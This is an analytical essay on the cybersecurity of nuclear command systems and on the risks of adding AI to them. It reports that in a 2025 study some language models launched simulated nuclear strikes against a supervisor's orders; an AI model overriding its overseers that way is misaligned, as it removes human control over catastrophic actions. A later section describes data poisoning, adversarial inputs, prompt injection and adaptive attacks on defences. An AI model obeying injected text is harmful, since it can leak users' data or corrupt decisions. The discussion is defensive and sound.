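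The program also used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers could not verify all its software, so they used seL4 to divide it into isolated compartments. They put less trusted software, such as the camera software, in its own compartment.

This time, the hackers started with full control of the camera's compartment. They could crash the camera software but could not get out of the compartment to reach the flight controls. In February 2017, the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, while malicious camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked its main mission computer. The attacks disabled some parts, but the helicopter kept flying safely, and the safety pilot on board did not have to touch the controls.

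These are unusually good tests because the attackers had more access than most real attackers would. The helicopter result also partly answers the objection about cost, since engineers verified a few thousand lines and used them to contain a much larger amount of ordinary code. But six weeks is short compared with the years a government could spend, and the tests covered only two kinds of aircraft. The hackers' failure is also weaker evidence than the proof, which covers every possible input but applies only to the code that the researchers verified.

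### Proofs written by AI

AI could remove much of the cost. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues asked language models to write programs for thousands of specifications and prove that each program met its specification. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in the language Dafny, which automates much of the proof, but on only 27 percent in Lean, where they had to write more of the proof themselves. Most of the tasks were small. Models have since become much better at writing machine-checked proofs.

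By early 2026, they were also working on complete, useful programs. Kim Morrison, an engineer who works on Lean, used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite zlib, a widely used data compression program, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because the checking program rejects any step that does not follow. An AI asked to look for bugs, by contrast, might miss some. If proofs become easy to produce, owners could verify large amounts of old code and update the proofs whenever the software changed.

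But people still have to check that the specification matches what they want. Suppose someone wants a program to sort a list, but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. An AI that writes both the specification and the proof could produce a valid proof for a useless program.

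The zlib work also shows that a program can have a flaw outside the part that was proved correct. The verified compression code was sound, but a researcher who later tested the program with large numbers of unusual inputs found a memory error in the software that Lean programs need to run.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof about software normally assumes that the hardware works as its makers describe. In 2018, researchers revealed that many modern processors could leak secrets through tiny differences in timing, even when they ran correct programs. The main seL4 proofs do not cover leaks through timing. They also cannot detect a counterfeit chip or a component altered before delivery.

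A proof can also be valid for the wrong requirement. If the engineer in the turbine example types 33,000 by mistake, the program will never pass on a limit above 33,000 and the proof will still be valid, but the turbine will break apart. An analog trip can also have the wrong setting, but an engineer can discover that by running the turbine, which is a test that a proof does not include.

False data is a greater problem for nuclear warning. NORAD's computers could have met their specifications in 1979 and still displayed the training tape as an attack. A proof about software would not have prevented the chip fault behind the 1980 false alarm, although a specification that required the message checks engineers added afterward might have caught the error. Verified software at a launch center would also accept a forged order from someone who had stolen the right codes.

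### What an analog backup costs

Analog safeguards have fewer hidden assumptions, but they limit what a system can do. Rob Manning of the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for electricity companies, told Power Magazine that he did not know how engineers would insert analog devices into today's grid. He expected unintended consequences and thought some newer functions would suffer, such as adding renewable energy and adjusting customers' demand. His objection applies more to replacing digital controls with analog ones than to adding a few analog trips around the most dangerous equipment.

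Utilities are also moving the other way, from analog to digital equipment. Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues write in *Securing the Modern Grid* (2025) that digital equipment lets companies monitor and control the grid in real time in ways that were impossible with analog equipment, but that it also gives attackers more ways in. A company that keeps both kinds of equipment has to buy parts and train people for both.

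Analog backups can also cost money because they are less precise. Their components drift with age and temperature, so engineers have to set them to trip further from the danger point. Suppose a reactor becomes unsafe at a pressure of 100 units. A digital instrument accurate to within 1 unit can trip at 99, but an analog backup accurate only to within 3 has to trip at 97, and the plant may have to run at a lower pressure to avoid unnecessary shutdowns.

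An analog trip may also fail without anyone noticing, while a digital channel can test itself constantly. If a trip breaks on average once in 50 years and technicians test it once a year, each failure will last an average of six months before a test finds it. The trip is therefore out of action about 1 percent of the time, the failure rate of the analog trip in the reactor example. Monthly tests would reduce this to less than 0.1 percent, but they would take 12 times as much work, and each test gives a technician another chance to leave the trip in the wrong position.

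An owner can monitor the trip electronically and keep it independent, as long as the monitoring equipment can read it but cannot change it. A data diode or a separate sensor can provide this read-only access. But if the owner adds a remote reset button, an attacker may be able to use it too.

### Using both

Verified software is better for the parts of a system that have to accept remote commands, because it can authenticate them and keep less trusted programs away from the controls. A non-digital safeguard is better where exceeding a simple physical limit, such as a turbine's maximum speed, would be disastrous. The safeguard can also catch some mistakes that a proof misses, such as a wrong number in a specification.

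This combination works well for a reactor because shutting it down is usually the safe response. Nuclear command is harder to protect this way, because a safeguard that blocks launches too readily would fail the "always" half of the standard. Early warning also has no fixed limit, like a turbine's maximum speed, that a simple analog device could check. The closest substitutes are a second, independent set of sensors and a sceptical officer.

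## How leaders react when they believe a command system is hacked

A working command system can still make a crisis more dangerous if its owners believe an enemy can disable it. A president who expects to lose contact with the missiles may make different decisions beforehand, even if no malicious code exists. Schneider and colleagues recall that Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, warned in 1987 that fear of their own vulnerability might lead the superpowers to seriously consider striking first.

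### Fear, caution and overconfidence

Many researchers, including Acton, warn that leaders may use nuclear weapons early for fear of losing them. Leaders who resist that pressure might still put their forces on alert, let junior commanders launch weapons, or have a machine launch them automatically. These steps make retaliation more certain but weaken leaders' control over their weapons.

Other researchers expect uncertainty to make leaders cautious. A launch order for a first strike has to travel over the same links as an order to retaliate, so leaders can't rely on a hacked system for either. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles to destroy an enemy's arsenal. If a hack stops half its launch orders, the country will destroy only about half the arsenal and face retaliation from the rest.

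Some political scientists think a government is more likely to start a nuclear war because it is confident in its own hack than because it fears it has been hacked. A government that is sure it can disable an enemy's launch system may send aircraft and missiles to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons while the system is down, which strategists call a counterforce attack.

Researchers long had little evidence for choosing among these predictions. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider complains that too much of the literature rests on unfounded hypotheses about how nuclear decision-makers would respond.

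### Why a secret exploit cannot deter

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) gives a reason to worry about the confident attacker. Nuclear weapons deter because their owners can reveal them. Owners lose little by doing so, since an enemy who learns how many missiles a country has still cannot reliably stop them all.

A cyber exploit usually works only while it is secret. If a government threatens to use one and gives enough detail to be believed, the target can find and repair the flaw. If the government gives no details, the target may assume it is bluffing. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem, and conclude that exploits are better for "winning" than for "warning." Stuxnet, for example, took years to develop, but software companies patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

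Suppose country A has secretly disabled nine-tenths of country B's missiles. B thinks they all work and expects A to back down in a crisis, but A knows that most do not and stands firm. If B knew the truth, it might accept a compromise, but A cannot tell B without giving it the chance to repair the missiles. Both countries may therefore take risks that at least one would avoid if they had the same information.

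What happens next depends on whether the hack is real, whether the target detects it and whether the target can repair the damage. Gartzke and Lindsay set out the likely results for a nuclear crisis:

| What the target knows | No real hack | Real hack |
|---|---|---|
| Detects nothing | Deterrence works | War becomes more likely |
| Detects a hack but cannot repair it | The enemy can bluff, or the target may strike before it loses its weapons | The enemy can demand concessions, or the target may strike before it loses its weapons |
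| Detects a hack and believes it has repaired it | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

The left-hand column includes false alarms. A government that wrongly believes it has been hacked may behave just like one that really has.

According to Gartzke and Lindsay, crises between a strong and a weak country, such as the United States and North Korea, are the most dangerous. The stronger country can probably hack the weaker one without detection, and would want to do so in case deterrence failed. But the hack makes deterrence more likely to fail, because the weaker country may rely on weapons that no longer work.

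The two researchers allow for exceptions. An attacker who has put malicious code where the target cannot quickly reach it could reveal the code and demand concessions. A general reputation for skilled hacking may also discourage enemies. And a target that discovers a hack might compromise instead of striking, because it has learned that it is weaker than it thought.

Their argument also implies that governments will use exploits together with ordinary force, because a blinded enemy eventually recovers. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. These cases are some evidence that governments combine the two methods. But neither country had nuclear weapons, so the cases do not show that governments would do the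 same against an enemy able to retaliate with them.

### A wargame with 115 teams

Schneider and colleagues tested the three predictions in a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary country, Our State, and chose a head of state, a defense minister and other officials. Our State and its neighbor, Other State, were equally strong, and both had nuclear missiles, bombers and submarines.

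In the first scenario, Other State stirred up a revolt in Gray Region, part of Our State, then declared the region its own and threatened to defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary. In the second, Other State invaded Our State and mobilised its nuclear forces, and players learned that it was considering using them first. Most teams played both scenarios, which took about three hours in total.

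The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions: an exploit against Other State's NC3, a vulnerability in the team's own NC3, both, or neither. The exploit had "a high probability of success" and would cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear attacks for an unknown length of time. It was fairly covert, although Other State might eventually identify the attacker. Teams did not know how long they would keep their access.

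The description of the vulnerability was nearly identical. Intelligence reports said that Other State had such an exploit against Our State and thought it would probably work. Players were also told that it was unclear how to fix the problem.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 percent of teams did, and all of them had the exploit.

| Condition | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
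|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half as often as exploit-only teams | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |

The share of teams that went on alert rose from 33 percent in the first scenario to 81 percent in the second. Almost 90 percent of the teams with an exploit went on alert. Teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so, which is the opposite of what the fear prediction implies.

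Only nine of the 97 teams that played the second scenario used nuclear weapons, and all nine were among the roughly half of teams that had an exploit. If exploits made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 500, so the link between exploits and nuclear use is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the gap between 21 and 11 percent amounts to only two or three teams, too few to show that also having a vulnerability made teams more careful.

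### What the players said

The players' explanations mostly support the prediction that uncertainty causes restraint. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. One wrote, "we didn't think we'd be able to with their cyber exploit." No team cited fear of a cyber vulnerability in its written plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

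Teams with an exploit were bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams described counterforce plans in writing. Twenty planned to use an exploit against Other State's nuclear forces, another 19 planned to combine one with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only four planned to attack without one. This fits Gartzke and Lindsay's argument that a temporary cyber advantage encourages a government to attack by other means before the advantage disappears.

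Many players thought hacking NC3 was less provocative than bombing, partly because it was harder to see. Some also hoped it would prevent a nuclear attack on their own country. In the first scenario, being vulnerable themselves seems to have discouraged some teams from using their exploit. It had no such effect in the second, when 92 percent of teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability used the exploit.

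Schneider and colleagues attribute this behaviour to overconfidence, because players trusted their own exploit more than they feared the enemy's. The wording that teams were given may explain part of the difference. Teams with an exploit read that it would probably work, while teams with a vulnerability read only that Other State thought its exploit would probably work. A player who believed the first statement more firmly than the second was not necessarily overconfident.

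Better evidence of overconfidence comes from the teams that had no exploit. In the second scenario, just over 30 percent of them included one in their plans, though they had been told they had no access to Other State's NC3. Some teams with a vulnerability also planned to patch it, although nobody had told them where it was.

### Handing over the power to launch

Some teams reacted to the vulnerability in a more worrying way. They tried to make sure that their weapons would still launch if a hacker cut off the leadership, rather than striking first. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability authorized lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and planned to tell Other State about the order.

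Other teams preferred automation. One planned to protect its NC3 by "disabling to bring to an autonomous level," and another wanted to emphasise "dead hand" orders, a reference to the Soviet Perimeter system. They hoped that Other State would see less point in hacking their command system if the weapons could launch without it. A player on another team wrote that the vulnerability had encouraged both autonomy and "movement to analogue NC2" (nuclear command and control).

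This evidence is weaker than the evidence about nuclear use. Schneider and colleagues say that "many" vulnerable teams delegated or automated launch authority, but they support this with quotations from plans and surveys and give no rates for each condition. The quotations show that some players considered these steps reasonable, but not how common the steps were or how much more often vulnerable teams took them than teams with secure systems.

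Delegation would have been dangerous in 2010, when a badly seated circuit card at F.E. Warren cut off communication with 50 missiles. Under the team's order, a local commander would have had to decide within minutes whether the cause was a fault or a successful attack on NC3, and a wrong decision could have started a nuclear war.

### What a wargame cannot show

The players knew that nobody would die, and few of them would ever advise a president. They included students, naval officers, diplomats and technology workers, and only about 16 percent described themselves as nuclear experts. Real leaders might be more cautious than the players, or they might be more likely to panic.

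Schneider and colleagues also made the exploit extreme to give cyber weapons every chance to affect decisions. They concede that such an exploit is unlikely unless a country's NC3 is highly centralised and has few backups. If remote access is as difficult as Lindsay thinks, real officials may have less confidence in their hackers, and so less reason to attack.

Nobody played Other State, so each team wrote one plan per scenario and never saw a response. This made the teams easy to compare but left out much of what makes a crisis dangerous. For example, a team could not discover halfway through that its missiles had stopped responding. The game therefore tested how people react when they learn that an enemy could hack them, not when they find that an attack has begun. It also could not test Gartzke and Lindsay's most dangerous case, in which two governments act on different beliefs about whose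 weapons work.

Subject to those limits, the game is good evidence that people do not automatically resort to nuclear weapons when they learn of a flaw in their command system. It is also reasonable evidence that people with a promising exploit are tempted to attack. Schneider and colleagues conclude that governments should build networks that are hard to disable as a whole, because attackers who doubt their exploits will work have less reason to use them.

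### Does automation make a nuclear threat more believable?

Leaders might also automate launch to frighten an enemy. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, since carrying it out would probably bring retaliation. A computer would launch despite that risk unless someone programmed it to take the risk into account. A leader who hands the decision to a computer is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window so that the other driver has to swerve.

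*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces. In one version, people kept control of the weapons, while in the other an AI system would launch them automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

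The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the general public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked 12.3 points higher than the other participants did. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed an attack, compared with 10.9 percent of the others. But they also thought an accidental launch was more likely, by over 13 points.

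The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who read both the ordinary and the automated threat in random order. Their support for attacking was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. However, they did not find the automated threat more believable. *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, puts their average estimate of the chance of Russian nuclear use at 38.5 percent for the ordinary threat and 39.1 percent for the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less certain about what a machine would do, or thought that backing down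 would be easier to justify to voters.

In a later essay, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), the two researchers write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The first experiment supported both claims, but the other two each supported only one. In all three, the researchers also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat. A real government would have to convince its enemy that the automated system was switched on, and the enemy might suspect a bluff.

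Even so, the results give governments a reason to consider automation for attack as well as defence. The imaginary Russian system protected an invasion, whereas Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation.

### Escaping one hackable system by adding another

An automated launch system needs sensors to detect an attack, software to interpret their readings and a way to send orders to the missiles, and an adversary can target all of these. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a hacker could try to disable such a system before a first strike, or trigger it to start a war between two enemies.

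Automation can turn a fairly harmless hack into a dangerous one. If a hacker cuts the link between a president and the missiles, the weapons normally stay where they are. But if a machine treats the broken link as a sign that the president is dead, the same hack satisfies one of the machine's conditions for launching. The hacker then needs only to fake readings from the sensors that detect nuclear explosions. In terms of the "always/never" standard, automation makes it harder to block a genuine launch but easier to cause a false one.

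Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of nuclear attack each year, and that hackers would prevent it from retaliating in 5 percent of cases. It would then need an automatic backup once every 20,000 years on average. If the backup always worked when needed, but also had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of launching because of false data, it would launch by mistake 20 times as often as it launched in response to a real attack that hackers had kept the country from answering.

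In this example, even if the machine deterred every attack, which supporters of automation would say is the backup's main purpose, it would only replace a 1 in 1,000 risk of nuclear war with another of the same size. A lower rate of false launches would make the machine the better choice, but engineers have no data from real nuclear wars to measure that rate.

An automatic launch system also removes the person who might notice a mistake. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not report it up the chain of command. The owner of an automatic system could keep an officer like Petrov with the power to stop a launch. But the enemy would then have less reason to believe that the launch was automatic, and a hacker could try to deceive the officer or block the order to stop.

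## What this means for AI in nuclear and other safety-critical decisions

Governments that have spoken publicly about AI and nuclear weapons mostly promise to keep a person in charge of launch decisions. Most of the uses they are considering come earlier, in software that sorts and combines the information that person sees.

### Current and planned uses

Computers already interpret some warning data. By the 1970s, Hays writes, American satellite systems used software to pick out a missile's heat from the background. Programmers wrote the rules for that software. In machine learning, engineers instead run a training process that adjusts a model's internal numbers until its answers fit a large set of examples, and they often cannot explain the resulting rules.

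The United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3, according to Hays. In 2026, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" while the Pentagon adopted AI for intelligence analysis, planning and office work. The one nuclear use they named was the cybersecurity of NC3. The headline of Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* indicates that an earlier head of Strategic Command had also endorsed that use.

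Other projects are closely related to nuclear warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile, and is meant to reduce false tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would find connections across satellite, radar and intelligence data. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Admiral Richard Correll, who now heads Strategic Command, wants to use AI for wargaming and decision support, and to flag signs of change before human analysts spot them. He also said that AI would not replace humans for key decisions.

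Reports of more dramatic plans often mix facts about contracts with guesses. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that Rhombus won a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for "strategic decision making." The magazine infers that such tools will help the United States attack enemy missiles before launch. The contract is evidence that the Air Force is buying AI forecasts, but not that anyone has connected them to nuclear command. Rhombus's software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate, but that 78 percent rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were.

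*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is more urgent. She writes that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, including intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. Her account is compatible with Scharre and Depp's if she is counting systems that inform nuclear decisions but are not part of NC3. An intelligence report that an AI model produced outside NC3, for a different purpose, can still shape a president's view of a warning.

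No public evidence shows that any government has given a modern AI model the authority to launch nuclear weapons, but a few people have recommended something close to it. In a 2019 essay, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the nuclear strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to respond. They proposed an automated system that would detect an attack and carry out responses the president had chosen in advance.

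Chris McGuire, a former US official, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that "AI has to be throughout our NC3 complex" because it would greatly improve early warning, but that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president.

### The argument from cyber vulnerability

People who object to AI in nuclear command on cybersecurity grounds rely on five claims. They say that AI adds software and data links that give attackers more ways in, that nobody can test its behaviour exhaustively, that a corrupted output could sway a decision, that the humans reviewing the output would not reliably notice the corruption, and that the benefits do not outweigh these dangers. The argument can fail if any one of these claims is false, and each claim is stronger for some uses of AI than for others.

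### Does AI add software and links?

Organizations often buy AI to join scattered data. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging missiles* reports that maintenance data for the Minuteman III is spread across 60 disconnected systems, and that the Air Force wants a single AI interface. Today, an intruder in one of those systems may find it hard to reach the others. An interface that reads all 60 could give the intruder access to all their data. If the interface can also write to them, the intruder could alter maintenance records for the whole missile force.

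Better warning may also require more connections. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Correll supported adding "non-traditional sensors" to missile warning because more sources would make warnings more accurate. Each added source also gives an attacker another place to insert false data. Correll wrote that the cybersecurity of the modernised systems "cannot be an afterthought," and credited congressional funding with large improvements over the previous two years.

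The best objection is that a model can run on an isolated network. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to let Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, run one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. Its scientists can therefore use the model without sending their questions to the company or connecting to the internet. They use it for research, not to command nuclear forces, but a command post could run a model in the same way.

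Such arrangements were still difficult in late 2025. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) wrote from Los Alamos, in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, that the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defence needs. They blamed slow procurement and a lack of computing infrastructure, among other things.

Isolating a system keeps remote attackers from reaching an AI model on it, but the model itself still has to be brought in from outside. A large model consists of billions of numbers, so inspectors cannot read it for hidden behaviour as they might a short program. Borja warns of a similar risk from spare parts with preinstalled malicious code. To be useful for warning, the model also needs fresh data from outside the system.

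AI always adds software, but the Los Alamos case shows that it does not have to add outside links. An isolated research assistant may need hardly any new links, while a model that combines warning data needs many because its data comes from different sources.

### Can anyone test a model thoroughly enough?

Real missile launches are too rare to test a warning model well. American controllers see about 200 a year, according to figures Borja cites. To be 95 percent confident that a model misjudges fewer than one launch in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 tests without an error. Collecting that many from real launches would take about 150 years. Engineers can simulate launches much faster, but they have no recording of a large nuclear attack to compare with the simulation.

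These figures are also valid only if the test launches resemble those the model will encounter later. An attacker will look for cases the testers missed. The three main ways to exploit a model are poisoning its training data, disguising what it sees, and hiding instructions in what it reads.

In data poisoning, an attacker slips altered examples into a model's training data. The model may then behave normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents this takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained language models of several sizes, the largest on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size. Many people had assumed that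 an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

The planted behaviour in that experiment was harmless, since the trigger phrase only made the models produce gibberish. A warning model would also not train on the open internet, where anyone can post a document. But it would probably train on recordings of foreign missile tests, and foreign governments decide how those tests look. A government could try to stage its tests to teach the model a misleading pattern, though it would have trouble finding out how American engineers used the recordings.

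An adversarial input is an image or signal that an attacker has changed slightly to deceive a trained model by exploiting the rules it has learned. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign and made a road-sign classifier label it as a speed limit sign, though a person would still have seen a stop sign. Shaping the heat of a rocket engine is much harder than applying a sticker, and an attacker could not practise on a secret model. Still, designers cannot assume that the software will classify a disguised signal correctly just because an officer would.

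Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they take in instructions and data as one stream of text. An attacker hides an instruction in a document, and the model may follow it as if it came from the user. Dullien's point that input can act as a program applies directly, since the attacker does not need a memory error. In June 2025, the company Aim Security revealed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a user's private data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

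Defences against prompt injection and similar tricks have often looked stronger than they were. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences. Against most of them, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, although the original developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The developers had tested against fixed attacks, while the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, as a hostile government would. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers might never eliminate prompt injection.

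Models can also behave badly even when no one attacks them. Fujimoto and Benz review a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most produced rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the danger. No official has proposed giving a chatbot the role of president, and these results have little bearing on missile-tracking software. They are more relevant to the wargaming and decision-support tools that Strategic Command wants, because a short test could easily miss a rare but extreme recommendation.

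Defenders of AI can reply that nobody has tested ordinary software or human officers exhaustively either. Engineers can also restrict a model with a small, verified program, as the verified kernel restricted the untrusted camera software on Boeing's helicopter. Such a program could stop a model that warns of attacks from sending orders or altering sensor data. But it would have to let the model report an attack, and it could not distinguish a true report from a false one.

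### How one model can undo three sensors

A corrupted output matters most if all the evidence commanders see comes through the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning center has three sensors and accepts whatever at least two of them report. An attacker has a 5 percent chance of corrupting each sensor, independently. The chance that exactly two are corrupted is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.71 percent, and the chance that all three are is 0.05³, or about 0.01 percent. The attacker therefore has about a 0.7 percent chance of deceiving the center.

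Now suppose one AI model reads all three sensors and gives commanders a single answer. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of corrupting the model, the answer will be false about 5.7 percent of the time. The center is then worse off than with one sensor and no model.

A good model might also help by recognising false readings. The last three rows of the table assume that it corrects half of them, which lowers each sensor's chance of corruption to 2.5 percent.

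| Arrangement (invented figures) | Chance that an attacker produces a false picture |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 5% |
| Two-of-three vote | 0.7% |
| One model reads all three, corrupted 5% of the time | 5.7% |
| Model corrects half the false readings, corrupted 5% of the time | 5.2% |
| Same model, corrupted 0.5% of the time | 0.7% |
| Same model, corrupted 0.1% of the time | 0.3% |

In this example, the model makes the center safer only if attackers corrupt it less than about 0.5 percent of the time, so it has to be roughly ten times as secure as each sensor. That may be achievable, since a model in a guarded building is easier to protect than a radar that receives signals from the sky, but the model's owners would need evidence that it is that secure.

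The center could also keep the simple vote and show it beside the model's answer. If the center reported an attack only when both agreed, a corrupted model alone could not create a false alarm. But the model could still hide a real attack, so this rule would protect the "never" side of nuclear command and weaken the "always" side. A safer rule is to use the model only to flag possible errors in the vote, never to overrule it, and leave commanders to resolve any disagreement.

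Many uses of AI would give an attacker much less influence over a launch decision. Hays rates automated launch decisions as high risk, and predictive maintenance and training simulators as low risk. Tools that choose which information leaders see first, or that reroute messages around damaged links, fall in between. A rerouting tool could accidentally leave out an important decision-maker, who might not know that a conference was taking place. Even a low-risk tool can do harm slowly. False maintenance advice could leave missiles unable to launch, although it would not start a war.

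### Would a human reviewer notice?

Experiments give good reason to doubt that people reliably catch a machine's mistakes. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid missed about 3 percent of important events, while those with a usually reliable aid missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to point out. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the instruments in front of them were correct.

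Experts also defer to machines. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong, much as an attacker would with a corrupted model.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
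|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the cases right when the supposed AI was wrong. Adding a second reviewer might help less than expected. If two reviewers each missed a false warning 54 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it 29 percent of the time. That rate would be higher for two officers looking at the same screen, because they will often make the same mistake.

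Neither experiment involved missile warning, where an error could kill millions and officers know that false alarms happen. The strongest objection is that people correctly doubted their computers' warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983. But those officers had specific grounds for doubt, such as missile counts that kept changing or other sensors that showed nothing. A model that has already combined all the sensor data could leave officers without a second source to check it against. If the model can also explain its conclusion fluently, a false warning may be more convincing than a strange number on a screen.

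Training can reduce deference to AI. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew a little about AI were most likely to trust it too much, and those who knew more were less likely to. An officer could also record a judgment from the raw data before seeing the model's answer, but this takes time, and warning crews have less than five minutes to decide whether to report an event.

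Real military mistakes are harder to interpret than experiments. Hays cites the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a warning about automation that leaves people too little time to think. The case is good evidence about time pressure, but it is poor evidence that people believe machines too readily, because crew members reported that the airliner was descending when the ship's computer had correctly recorded it as climbing.

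Agahi points to a February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. The US military was using AI to identify targets in that war, though this alone does not establish that an AI error led to the strike. The strike shows how serious the consequences can be if officers do not check the intelligence behind a target.

Williams thinks promises to keep a "human in the loop" are insufficient because, if AI shortens the time for a decision so much that people need AI to keep up, they may have no practical way to disagree with it.

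### The case for AI as a defender

AI could also make nuclear command harder to attack, for example by reading intrusion records like those nobody looked at in GAO's weapon tests. Hays says AI could detect jamming or a cyberattack and reroute messages faster than a human operator. Lohn found no single answer on whether AI favours attackers or defenders, so officials have to judge the benefit for each system.

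Agahi describes how a model could cross-check sensors by comparing the infrared pattern of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or by detecting readings that suggest a broken instrument. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* notes that faster processing of satellite and radar data could give leaders more time to decide. The same organisation warns that AI could set off an arms race if it helped one country track another's nuclear forces, because countries might doubt that they could still retaliate after an attack.

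There is little public evidence of these benefits in practice. Rhombus told Politico that its software had helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use. That example is encouraging, but it is the company's own account. A model would probably have caught the false alarm of 1980 easily, but engineers solved that problem with ordinary error checks, which are cheaper and easier to test.

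The benefits and dangers also depend on where engineers put the model. An intrusion detector can work from a copy of the network's records, sent to it through a one-way data diode. Someone who corrupts the detector can make it miss an intruder or raise false alarms, but cannot use it to change an order or a radar reading. A sensor-checking model can add a note beside the original readings without replacing them. Cyber vulnerability is a weak argument against these designs but a strong one against a model that replaces the separate readings with one answer, especially if commanders have only minutes to question it.

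### Promises to keep humans in control

The best-known American promise, made in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, is to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. McGuire recalled that when he suggested a similar commitment in 2021, Pentagon officials found it odd and asked why anyone would let AI make such a decision. Britain and France adopted versions of the promise later in 2022. In 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, repeated the American wording to Congress and said AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

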